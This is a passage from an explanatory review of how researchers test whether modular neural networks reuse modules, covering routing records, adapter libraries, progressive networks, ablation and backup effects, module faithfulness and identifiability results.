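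The row would be a better record if the skills stayed frozen and the network learned only which ones to use. *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* also tests this, and accuracy falls from 68.0% to 66.4% on one pretrained network and from 69.0% to 65.3% on another, which is below the 67.4% of a single shared adapter. The finer-grained version loses only about one point on each network, but it gives a task many rows in every layer, which makes the record harder to read. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* uses this finer-grained version with frozen skills to model new players from a few examples, so in that case a player's row does describe a combination of unchanged skills.

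### Robot tasks and reordered modules

Routing records are somewhat better evidence when the tasks have an obvious structure to compare them with. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, trained one network on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. The network has four layers of four modules, and a router sets the strength of every connection from one layer to the next, so 48 numbers describe the routing at any moment. Yang and colleagues recorded these numbers while the robot worked and plotted them with t-SNE, which shows each list of numbers as a point on a flat picture and tries to keep similar lists close together. Each task formed its own cluster. The clusters for opening and closing a drawer were close together, as were those for opening and closing a window.

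The separate clusters are expected because the router receives the identity of the task. The closeness of the pairs is more interesting because that identity is an arbitrary code, which doesn't indicate that opening a drawer resembles closing one. If closeness were random, a given task among the ten would have a one-in-nine chance of being nearest to its partner, and two such matches would have roughly a one-in-81 chance. But Yang and colleagues judged closeness by eye, and t-SNE can distort distances between clusters. The router also receives the current state of the scene, so opening and closing a drawer may produce similar routing because they involve the same object, even though the movements go in opposite directions.

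Researchers often accept records that are hard to read because soft routing can perform much better than hard routing. In Yang and colleagues' tests on 50 robot tasks, soft routing succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 22.9% for a version with hard routing, which would have given a simple list of modules.

*Compositional Models* (Zhmoginov, Sandler and Bashkirova, 2021) describes a network whose routing record includes the order of the modules as well as which ones are used. All the modules have the same shape, so the network can use any module in any layer, and can use the same one several times. Each task has its own mixing weights, which blend the modules' parameters separately for each layer. Training often pushes each layer's weights towards a single module, and the record is then a sequence with one module per layer. One image classifier ended up with the sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, 3,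 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4.

Their best evidence comes from nine tasks that they built by combining three datasets of handwritten characters with three kinds of image: the originals, blurred copies, and copies showing only the outlines. Each task has two known relations, one to the tasks with the same kind of image and one to the tasks with the same characters. Both appeared in the routing, where tasks with the same kind of image used the same modules in their first few layers, and tasks with the same characters used the same modules in their last layers. The network had nine modules, so if each task picked one at random for a given layer, three particular tasks would agree only once in 81 times. The pattern also makes sense because early layers can convert each kind of image into a common format for the later layers to classify.

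In that experiment, Zhmoginov and colleagues trained the nine tasks together. They also tried new tasks, using modules from a network trained on five sets of photographs. They kept the old modules and adjusted the mixing weights, the normalisation parameters and the last layer. They copied the initial mixing weights from one of the earlier tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three such starting points, and for a conventional network in which they adjusted only the normalisation parameters and the last layer.

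| New task | Start from ImageNet | Start from CIFAR-100 | Start from Food-101 | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 57.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 | 55.6 |
| Cars | 51.0 | 46.7 | 42.2 | 49.2 |
| Aircraft | 43.9 | 42.6 | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| Handwritten characters | 85.0 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 |

For dog breeds, starting from ImageNet's weights gave 57.6% and starting from the food task's gave 36.5%. The compilers of the dog dataset took their pictures from ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so the two tasks are related. But ImageNet was also the best start for cars and aircraft, possibly because it is the broadest of the earlier tasks.

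The large gaps make it hard to infer how tasks relate from the final weights. If training always found the best combination of modules, the starting point wouldn't matter. Zhmoginov and colleagues note that networks starting from the food task still got over 99% of their training images right and did worse only on images they had not seen. So several combinations of old modules can fit a new task's training data about equally well, and which one the record contains depends partly on where training started.

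### Choosing from a library of adapters

By 2026 people had publicly shared enough adapters for researchers to study reuse on a much larger scale. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face host thousands of adapters for the same pretrained networks. Choosing a few of them for a new task produces a record of which modules were used, and each module has a known origin, or at least a label.

*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses adapters by comparing tasks. The system keeps a small set of examples for each of many known tasks and finds the adapter that scores best on each set. For each new question, it finds the known tasks whose examples are most similar and combines their adapters. With 48 adapters, it reached 101.2% of the score that each task's own adapter achieved. On tasks without their own adapter,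 it beat the strongest rival method by 5.2 points. Similarity between texts is evidently a useful guide to which adapters will help. But the selection rule looks for similar tasks, so we learn nothing about how tasks relate when it picks adapters from similar ones.

*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) compares questions with adapters less directly. For each adapter, it records the direction in which the adapter typically changes the network's internal values on examples of its own task. It then runs a new question through every adapter and chooses those that change the values in nearly their usual direction. The most relevant experiment hides each task's own adapter, so the system must choose among the other 47. The smaller of two networks then scored 47.7 on average, compared with 58.2 with the task's own adapter.

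In some groups of tasks, though, the borrowed adapters did better. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, they scored 64.0 and the tasks' own adapters scored 53.0, so an adapter's label isn't always a good guide to which tasks it suits. On the larger network, the borrowed adapters scored 60.0 on the same questions and the tasks' own scored 76.0. The test has only about 50 questions per task, so part of this reversal may be noise. If it is real, whether one task's adapter suits another task depends on the underlying network as well as on the two tasks.

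A system that learns how to weight the adapters could provide more independent evidence, since nobody tells it which tasks are similar. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tried this with 958 adapters that users had uploaded for one language model. For each of 62 tasks, they selected up to 30 adapters and used 100 examples to learn how heavily to weight each one. They also trained a new adapter on the same examples and could add it to the mixture.

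The learned weights were a poor guide to relevance. For each task, Liu and colleagues looked at the 20 adapters that scored best when used individually. The top scorer got about the same weight as the other 19 when the new adapter was absent, and the new adapter got much more weight than any of the 20 when it was present.

Liu and colleagues also ran a control that would be useful for almost any usage record. They replaced the parameters of the public adapters with random numbers of about the same size and relearned the weights. The new adapter alone had an average accuracy of 65.7%. Adding 30 well-chosen public adapters raised this to 67.5%, and adding 30 with random parameters raised it to 67.2%. Adapters that had never learned anything were almost as good, so a list of the 30 well-chosen adapters would not by itself show that the new task had borrowed their skills. They suggest that the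 extra adapters mainly keep the system from fitting its 100 examples too closely. Without the new adapter, however, selecting public adapters by score clearly beat selecting them at random.

Real transfer did occur when the library contained adapters trained on closely related tasks. Liu and colleagues trained their own adapter for each of the 62 tasks and used these as a second library. For each task, they combined its own adapter with the nine others that scored best on it, and the results were consistently better than with the public adapters. They then excluded the five best of the other adapters, then the ten best, and so on up to 20, each time filling the nine places with the next best. Accuracy fell steadily until the mixture did hardly better than one filled with random numbers.

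## How can one tell whether the new task depends on a module it activates?

The learned weights didn't show how little the public adapters contributed, so Liu and colleagues had to use random adapters to find out. An active module has little or no effect if the next layer multiplies its output by parameters close to zero, or if another part of the network cancels it.

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) describes a network in which a new module can easily cancel the output of the old ones. For each new task, the network freezes the old modules and adds a new one. Each old module outputs an action, and the new module blends these actions, using weights that add up to 1, and then adds its own correction. For example, if the blend would move a robot arm 4 cm to the left and the correction is 7 cm to the right, the arm moves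 3 cm to the right. The part that computes the correction also receives the blend, so it can learn to cancel any blend and substitute its own action. The weights would still add up to 1, even though the old modules had not supplied the solution. On the second task there is only one old module, so its weight is 1 whether or not it helps.

Researchers have roughly four ways to check whether the new task depends on a module. From the weakest test to the strongest, they can look at how much weight the network gives the module, disturb its output slightly, remove it, or replace it with an untrained one.

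### How much weight the module gets

Kushawaha and colleagues go a little beyond weights in their robot networks by measuring the size of the signal that each old column sends to the new one, after the signal has passed through the gate. A column's "transfer share" is the size of its signal divided by the total size of all the signals, including the new column's own. When a real robot arm learned to close a box, the old columns had a combined share of 80%, with 53% from five skills learned on the real arm and 27% from skills learned in simulation.

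Sizes can mislead because opposite signals cancel. If two old columns send 5 and −5 and the new column itself contributes 2.5, the sizes add up to 12.5 and the old columns have a share of 80%, although their signals add up to zero. The measured shares look sensible, since columns for picking up a milk carton or bread usually get most of their borrowed signal from earlier pick-and-place columns. But to show that closing the box depends on the old columns, someone would have to shut their gates and see whether the robot still succeeds.

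Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ran this kind of check on three mixture-of-experts language models. They tested five layers in each model, at 200 places in a text per layer. At each place, they removed the active expert with the highest routing weight and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they did the same for the active expert with the lowest weight. If weight indicates importance, removing the highest-weight expert should do more damage. It reliably did so in only one of the 15 layers, the last layer of the OLMoE model, where the difference was small. Four statistics gathered over a whole text, such as how often the router picks an expert, did not reliably predict the damage in any layer.

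Many of the experts a model activates can be removed with little effect on its predictions. OLMoE runs eight experts per token in each layer. When Engmann and colleagues removed the seven with the highest weights from an early or middle layer, the average loss rose by less than 0.083, equivalent to a drop of less than about 8% in the probability of the correct token. In the last layer, it rose by 0.431, a drop of about 35%.

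These averages can hide large effects on particular words. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with a different kind of router, removing one top-weighted expert after the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) describes a case in which an expert matters for the correct answer despite a low routing score. Routing weight is therefore a poor guide to how much an expert matters, whether the weight is high or low.

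### Small disturbances in progressive networks

Rusu and colleagues tested dependence more directly in progressive networks, where each new game gets its own column and the old columns stay frozen. In the second column, each layer above the first receives the output of the layer below it in its own column and also, through lateral connections, the output of the layer below in the old column:

hᵢ⁽²⁾ = f(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁⁽²⁾ + Uᵢ hᵢ₋₁⁽¹⁾).

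Here hᵢ⁽²⁾ is the output of layer i in column 2, Wᵢ contains the new column's own parameters, Uᵢ contains the lateral connections, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and U, so the new column can use, modify or ignore the old features. A third column would receive signals from both earlier ones. In practice, the lateral signals also pass through a small trainable layer.

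Every old column runs on every new game, so a usage record would always list all of them. To find out which ones the network relies on, Rusu and colleagues compute what they call the Average Fisher Sensitivity (AFS). For feature m in layer i of column k, it is

F(i, k, m) = average of (∂ log π(a | s) / ∂ĥ)²,

AFS(i, k, m) = F(i, k, m) / [F(i, 1, m) + F(i, 2, m) + …].

The policy π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and ĥ is the feature's output, rescaled so that features with large outputs don't look more important. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the feature would change the logarithm of that probability. Squaring it removes the sign, and the average runs over many moments of play. Dividing by the sum over columns turns the sensitivity into a share, and adding these shares across a layer's features gives each column a score for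 that layer.

The published formula compares each feature only with the same-numbered feature in other columns, so every feature in a one-column network would score 1. But Rusu and colleagues report scores that vary across the features of a one-column network, so they presumably divided by the sum over all the features in the layer.

Their alternative, Average Perturbation Sensitivity (APS), adds random noise to the outputs of one layer in one column while the network plays, and increases the noise until the network's score falls by half. If this takes noise with variance σ², the layer's raw sensitivity is 1/σ², and its APS is that number divided by the sum of the raw sensitivities for the same layer across all columns. For example, if the score halves at a variance of 0.5 for the old column and 2 for the new one, the raw sensitivities are 2 and 0.5, and the APS values are 80% and 20%. This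 method was too slow to use widely, but on variants of the game Pong it gave very similar results to AFS.

Both measures are shares, so they don't show how sensitive the network is overall. Suppose a layer's raw sensitivity is 3 in the old column and 1 in the new one. The old column's share is 75%. If the raw sensitivities were 0.03 and 0.01, its share would still be 75%, although the network would be a hundred times less sensitive to both columns. This could happen if an agent presses the fire button almost all the time, whatever is on the screen. Anyone who reports that a new task relies 75% on an old module should therefore report the raw sensitivities too.

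### What the Pong networks reused

The Pong variants are useful because people know how they differ. The networks have two convolutional layers, which look for small visual patterns anywhere in the picture, and a fully connected layer, which combines the results to choose an action. Rusu and colleagues describe what the second column reused in each case:

| First game | Second game | What the network reused | What it learned again |
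|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Pong flipped left to right | Both convolutional layers | Most of the fully connected layer |
| Pong | Zoomed Pong | Low-level vision | Mid-level vision |
| Pong | Pong with visual noise | Part of low-level vision | Some low-level vision |
| Pong with visual noise | Pong | All of vision | |

These results make sense. Flipping the picture moves the ball and paddle but leaves them looking much the same, so the network has to learn new connections between positions and actions. Filters trained on a noisy screen also work on a clean one, but filters trained on a clean screen may not work on a noisy one, so how much one game can reuse from another depends on which the network learned first. A symmetrical measure, such as the number of modules two tasks share, can't show this difference.

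Saying that a network reuses "low-level vision" can also overstate how much it reuses. In a one-column Pong network, only one of the first layer's eight feature maps (each made by sliding one filter over the whole image) had much effect, and the two-column networks used the same one. Its filter seems to be enough to detect both the ball's motion and the paddle's position. Treating the whole layer as a module would therefore imply that the new solution depends on all eight filters, when it depends mostly on one.

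The gap between the old features available to a network and those it relies on grows as the network gets larger. On Atari games, networks with two, three and four columns had 12, 24 and 36 old feature maps available in one layer, and they relied on a smaller proportion of them with each added column.

### Removing the module

Slightly changing a module's output may not reveal that the network needs the module. Suppose an agent jumps whenever a module's output is above 0, and the output is usually 10. Changing the output to 9.9 makes no difference, but removing the module (ablation) stops the agent from jumping, which reveals the dependence.

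The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the module's output. Researchers often use zero, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero there. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that using zero can mislead. Yavuz gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and picked 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But when he gave the chosen neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed.

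The neurons' outputs were nearly the same for every question. The model needed this steady signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about the particular question. Similarly, the new parts of a modular network might come to rely on a reused module's typical output as a fixed offset. Zeroing that output would then do damage even if nothing the module had learned about the earlier task was relevant. Replacing the module's output with its output on other inputs could distinguish this case from one where the new task uses the module's information about the input. The noise test in progressive networks would tend to give a module that supplies only a fixed offset a low score, because the test scales the noise to how much the output normally varies.

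### Modules that cover for each other

Ablation can also make an important module look useless. Suppose modules A and B can both do something that the new task needs, and the network gets the following results:

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| A | 90% |
| B | 90% |
| A and B | 50% |

When either of two modules is enough for the task, someone who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they account for 40 points. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They show that methods which estimate each part's effect from gradients can miss OR gates completely, and AFS is also a gradient measure. In an AND gate, the task needs both modules, so removing either one loses all 40 points, and adding the two effects gives 80.

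In an OR gate, both parts may be working all along. But networks can also compensate, with one part doing more after another is removed. The main study of this is *The Hydra Effect* by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023). They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model about 1,200 prompts that ask for a fact. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer.

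When McGrath and colleagues disabled a layer that had raised the answer's score, a later attention layer often began to raise it more. Some late layers that normally lower the score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. So if a layer there contributes 10 points directly, removing it may lower the score by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a part is unimportant because removing it has little effect.

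*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for hidden backups. Its main example is the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2, a small language model, completes with "Mary". Three attention heads (parts of attention layers) normally contribute heavily to producing the name. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

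In an intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can provably look exactly like a part that does nothing. One test therefore measures how much removing each part lowers performance, first in the intact network and again after removing the parts already known to matter, and looks for an increase. For example, if module B is a backup for module A, removing B might have no effect at first but lower performance by 40 points once A is gone. Removing an irrelevant module C would have no effect either time. In GPT-2, the test ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

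The test also takes far fewer runs than trying every combination. A network with 30 modules has about a billion possible sets to remove, while this test needs only two runs for each candidate, plus two shared ones. However, the researcher must already know a set of parts to remove first. The experiments on compensation also used ordinary language models, so we don't know how common compensation is among modules that engineers designed to be separate.

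Unlike the spell on the salt, a module with a backup can contribute to the result even if the network would do just as well without it. If one cook salts the soup, and another would have done it otherwise, the first cook's salt still explains the taste. To find out what a module contributes when everything is working, researchers can remove it while holding possible backups at their usual outputs. When Gong and colleagues did this with the known backup heads, the preference for "Mary" fell by a further 0.57.

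### Whether the earlier learning helped

A finished network can depend on an old module that made the new task harder to learn. Rusu and colleagues found signs of this in 72 three-column networks, each trained on two Atari games and then on one of 12 others. They compared the networks' sensitivities with their transfer scores, where a transfer score is a network's average score over all of training as a percentage of what a new column achieves by itself.

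Transfer was worst when the new column depended completely on the old columns for vision and learned no visual features of its own, and best when it added new features to the old ones. PathNet's overlap didn't track its speed-up either. To explain the poor transfer, Rusu and colleagues suggest that old features may lead training quickly to a poor solution that is hard to improve, or that they may be good enough for the agent to get by without exploring better strategies. In either case, ablation would show that the network needs the old columns, but not that it might have done better if it had never had them.

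To measure what earlier learning contributed, one has to change the old column before training the new one. Rusu and colleagues did this with a control whose old column had random, frozen parameters. The new column could still learn to use the old one, but the old one contained nothing learned from an earlier game. The table gives mean transfer scores, with medians in brackets.

| Network | Pong variants | Atari games | 3D mazes |
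|---|---|---|---|
| New column alone | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| With a random frozen column | 134% (131%) | 96% (95%) | 185% (108%) |
| With a trained frozen column | 209% (169%) | 132% (112%) | 491% (115%) |

On the Pong variants, a trained column raised the mean score by 109 points over a single column. A random column raised it by 34, so nearly a third of the gain didn't require earlier learning. The extra connections give the new column more parameters to train, and even random filters can pass on useful information about the screen. The remaining 75 points are a reasonable estimate of what the earlier learning added, assuming these other benefits are about the same for a trained column.

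On Atari, however, a random column was slightly worse than none, so earlier learning can account for the whole gain. In the mazes, the means suggest a large benefit from earlier learning, but the medians are only 115% and 108%, so a few very large improvements must account for most of the difference in the means. All these scores are averages of the best three of 25 training runs, so they show what the networks can achieve rather than how they usually perform.

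Comparison with a random column is a better test of whether earlier learning helped than of whether the new task depends on a module. A network trained with a random column may come to rely on it, so removing the column afterwards could greatly reduce performance. A high AFS or a large ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a module contributes something it learned on an earlier task. Better performance than with a random column is evidence that it does, but it doesn't show that the particular earlier task mattered, since a column trained on another game might have helped just as much. A stricter control would use a column trained on an unrelated game, which would also have learned to process game screens. Only the advantage over that column could be credited to the particular earlier game.

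## Does a reused module do the same job in the new task?

A network can rely heavily on an old module in a new task without using it for its old purpose. Even a frozen module may receive different inputs on the new task. Suppose every ball in the old task's photographs was red, and nothing else was. The module may have learned to detect balls or to detect red things, and its outputs on those photographs fit both descriptions. On a new task with green balls and red cars, a ball detector would respond to the balls, while a detector of red things would respond to the cars.

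To find out, researchers need to describe the module's job and compare that description with the module's outputs. Neural module networks are convenient for this because module names such as "find" and "count" already describe jobs. For several years, people mostly checked these names by looking at a few examples. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked them systematically in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* by measuring what they call module-wise faithfulness, the degree to which each module's output is what a person would expect from its name.

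### Comparing outputs with names

Their first network works on NLVR2, a dataset in which each example has two photographs and a sentence, and the network has to decide whether the sentence is true. Subramanian and colleagues gave it the correct program for each sentence, so they could not blame a wrong output on a bad choice of modules. The program for "All the dogs are black" is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

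If there are two dogs and only one is black, "find" should mark both and "filter" should keep the black one. The counts are then 2 and 1, so the sentence "all the dogs are black" is false. Subramanian and colleagues show a network that correctly answers "false" even though its "find" misses one of the dogs. They explain that "find" is also doing the job of "filter" by looking only for black dogs.

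If the other modules had all done their jobs, this mistake would have made the answer wrong, because both counts would have been 1. A later module must have compensated, possibly "count", which in the most flexible version of the network also receives information about the photographs and can do some of the finding itself.

For many sentences, the network gets the right answer without any correction even when one module takes over another's job. To check "There are two black dogs", the network only has to count the output of filter[black](find[dogs]). If "find" returns only black dogs, "filter" has nothing to remove, and the count is still right. Training on answers alone therefore can't distinguish this division of labour from the intended one.

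Experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should pick out in 536 examples, to measure how often the modules did their own jobs. Each module assigns a probability to every box in the network's own set of candidates and picks those above 0.5. A pick is correct if it overlaps closely enough with one of the experts' boxes. Precision is the share of picked boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 2/3 give an F1 score of 0.57. Even a perfect module would average an F1 score of only 0.89, because the candidate boxes don't always fit the experts' boxes.

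| Version of the network | Correct answers | F1, all modules | F1, "find" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| "Count" only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| "Count" also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| The same, with words stripped of context | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" trained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
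| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The flexible version was almost as accurate as an ordinary network without modules, which got 71.7% of the answers right. But its modules' outputs had little to do with their names, with an F1 score of 0.11. Using the program to explain its answers would mostly have meant describing steps that the network didn't carry out.

These scores depend on how one averages them and how strictly one treats near misses. Under three other scoring methods, the flexible version scored 0.11, 0.39 and 0.25, and the version with both changes scored 0.38, 0.55 and 0.62. The version with both changes is clearly more faithful under each method, but still well below the maximum.

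### Making modules more faithful

The largest single improvement in the table comes from making "count" less capable. When "count" only adds up the probabilities it receives, it can't do the other modules' work, so the network can give the right answer only if "find" and "filter" produce sensible probabilities. But plain addition counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The version that allows for overlaps handles both problems with fewer than 300 parameters, and it still has no access to the photographs.

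Removing context from the representation of each word helps for a different reason. Language networks represent a word as a list of numbers that also carries information about the words around it. In the phrase "red car", the numbers for "car" may already include redness, so "find" can look for red cars even if it attends only to "car". Subramanian and colleagues describe a case where "find" should have marked some llamas but marked none, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and no llama in the photographs was eating. When they removed the other words before computing the numbers for "llamas", the module marked the right boxes. So "find" can do different jobs in different sentences, even with the same parameters and the same word to look for.

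Subramanian and colleagues also trained "find" and "filter" beforehand on questions such as "Are there any red cars?", using images in which people had already labelled the objects. An extra term in the loss penalised the modules for marking the wrong boxes. Together with the other changes, this made the network 2.5 points less accurate than the flexible version. They consider this drop minimal. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the drop is roughly an eighth of the network's advantage over guessing.

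Even in a fairly faithful network, a module's name can be accurate for some inputs and not others. The "find" module had an average faithfulness of 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Someone who had tested the module on dogs and then saw it active on a task about safety pins would be badly misled about what it was doing.

Their second network answers questions from DROP, a dataset of text passages whose questions often require sorting or arithmetic. Its modules mark words instead of boxes, by spreading a total probability of 1 over the passage. For 215 questions, Subramanian and colleagues annotated the stretches of text that each module should have marked, and computed

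I = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability the module gave to the i-th correct stretch. With natural logarithms, a module that gives probability 0.5 to the only correct stretch scores 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 scores 4.6. Lower scores are better, but with several correct stretches even a perfect module can't reach zero, so the numbers are mainly useful for comparing networks on the same questions.

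A network trained with correct programs for some of the questions scored 11.2 on faithfulness, where lower is better, and 65.3 on its answers. Extra supervision of the modules that find numbers and dates improved faithfulness to 6.5 and raised the answer score slightly, to 65.7, so greater faithfulness doesn't always reduce accuracy. Faithfulness worsened to 8.4 in a network without modules for sorting and comparing. That network has to answer a question about the longest touchdown with find[touchdown] alone, so "find" has to pick out the longest one instead of marking every touchdown.

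In a network trained without any programs, low faithfulness came from a module that could extract the answer directly, without the reasoning steps. Removing that module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

Testing whether a network can reuse its modules in new programs requires no annotation, but on NLVR2 it would not have detected unfaithful modules. Subramanian and colleagues tried longer programs than those in training, programs with more uses of "filter", and programs that combined two modules that had never occurred together. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

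On DROP they found the opposite. When they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on questions about minimums and "less than", supervising the modules' outputs raised the score on the new questions from 32.3 to 78.3. Faithful modules can evidently make reuse much more successful, but a good score on new questions is not good evidence that the modules are faithful.

### Inferring a function from activity

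Experts can't compare most modules' outputs with boxes drawn on a photograph. In an adapter inventory or a mixture of experts, people usually infer what a module does from the tasks that activate it. If a module is active on counting tasks, they call it a counting module, and when it activates on a new task, they conclude that the network is counting.

Neuroscientists have long argued about the same inference. Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, and researchers sometimes infer that a person is engaged in whatever process usually activates those regions. For example, one group found more activity in the striatum, a region linked with reward, when mother rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reasoning "reverse inference".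 He points out that it isn't deductively valid but can still provide some evidence. How much it provides depends particularly on the region's selectivity, which is high if few other processes activate it.

How much we can infer from a module being active depends on how selective the module is. Suppose 20% of tasks involve counting, and a module is active on 90% of them and on 40% of the others. Out of 1,000 tasks, it is active on 180 of the 200 that involve counting and on 320 of the 800 that don't. If we know only that the module is active on some task, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the task involves counting is 180/500, or 36%. That is higher than 20%, but the task still probably doesn't involve counting.

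Now suppose the module is active on only 5% of the other tasks. It is then active on 180 counting tasks and 40 others, and the probability rises to 180/220, or 82%. If it were instead active on every counting task but still on 40% of the others, the probability would be only 38%. Showing that a module is active on nearly all counting tasks is therefore weak evidence that a new task using it involves counting. It is more useful to measure how often the module is active on other tasks, and polysemantic experts in language models can be active on many of them.

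The result also depends on how common counting is among the tasks one might meet. If 2% of tasks involve counting, even the selective module gives a probability of only 27%. This makes new tasks harder to explain, because people measure activity on the tasks they already have, and a new kind of task may come from a very different mixture.

These calculations concern what the new task involves. Even if it involves counting, another module might be doing the counting. But engineers have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can run a module by itself on inputs of their choice and see what it does.

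### When the training data determine the modules

A module's function is much easier to test if training tends to produce modules with clear functions. The example with f and f + g showed that two networks can give identical answers but divide the computation differently among their modules. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) work out when this can't happen, or can happen only to a limited extent.

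They study an artificial case in which the right modules are known. A "teacher" network has a set of modules and solves each task with a different mixture of them:

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + zₙΘₙ,

where Θⱼ stands for the parameters in module j, zⱼ for its weight in the task, and W for the first layer of the network that does the task. A network that produces another network's parameters in this way is called a hypernetwork. A "student" of the same design trains on the teacher's inputs and outputs. It never receives the weights or the modules and has to work out both.

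Schug and colleagues prove that a student which fits the training tasks perfectly can also solve every other mixture of the modules, provided that three main conditions hold:

- Every module occurs in at least one training task.
- The training tasks connect the modules. One can get from any module to any other through a chain of tasks in which each shares a module with the next.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

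The proof also needs technical assumptions, for instance that the inputs cover all possible values. The number of training tasks required grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

The least obvious condition is that the training tasks must connect all the modules. Suppose the training tasks combine module 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has trained on every module, but it will probably fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. Hidden neurons have no fixed order, so the student may store the neurons of modules 1 to 3 in one order and those of modules 4 to 6 in another. Each group works by itself, but adding parameters from both groups mixes up unrelated neurons. Training on tasks that also combine 3 with 4 forces the student to use the same order for all six modules.

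In experiments, student networks also failed on new combinations of modules when each training task used only one module, because no task connected one module to another. People often train adapters one at a time this way, though the frozen network they share may keep the adapters' neurons in a consistent order.

Even when all the conditions hold, the student does not necessarily have the teacher's modules. It has them only up to a linear transformation, which means that each of its modules can be a mixture of the teacher's. For example, with two teacher modules Θ₁ and Θ₂, the student's modules could be Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂. It would still solve every task perfectly, but with very different weights:

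| What the task needs | Teacher's weights | Student's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only Θ₁ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Only Θ₂ | (0, 1) | (½, −½) |
| Θ₁ + Θ₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The first two tasks share no modules in the teacher but use exactly the same modules in the student. The student uses a single module only for the task that needs both parts. A list of active modules would therefore misrepresent the student, even though it had, in a mathematical sense, discovered the right structure.

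A preference for sparse weights could favor the teacher's solution, which has four nonzero weights, over the student's, which has five. Schug and colleagues cite related work by Lachapelle and colleagues showing that a sparsity penalty can separate the components in a simpler setting. Otherwise, researchers can compare the whole pattern of weights instead of individual modules. When the training tasks met the conditions, a simple linear formula could recover the teacher's weights from the student's almost perfectly, even for new combinations.

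Real networks meet these conditions only loosely, if at all. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a student that fits it perfectly, and Schug and colleagues can't guarantee that ordinary training will find the modular solution. A student with more modules than it needs could use a separate module for each task and ignore what the tasks have in common. In their experiments on tasks that switch modules fully on or off, a slight excess helped training, but the student recovered the modules noticeably less well once it had more than twice as many modules or eight times as many hidden neurons as it needed. For a real task, nobody knows how many modules are needed, or whether the task is made of modules at all.

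The problem is easier when the data include intermediate steps. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers tasks with T steps, where each step is one of D possible subtasks. If different subtasks always produce distinguishable outputs, a learner can identify them from a number of training tasks roughly proportional to D and then handle about D^T tasks, or 100,000 for ten subtasks and five steps. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives conditions under which data on written reasoning determine the underlying skills up to a relabelling, which is a much stricter result than determining them up to a mixture. Neither result implies that a particular part of a network carries out a particular step, because a learner could identify all the subtasks correctly and still spread each of them over the whole network.

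Designers can also limit which jobs a module could be doing by restricting its inputs. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network that sends two inputs to separate blocks and combines the blocks' outputs in a later layer. One of its tasks was to learn a bell-shaped function, which one can compute by squaring each input, adding the squares and applying an exponential. Each block's output was a quadratic function of its input, as this method requires. Neither block could have done the other's job, because neither received the other's input.

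### Modules that control a robot's directions

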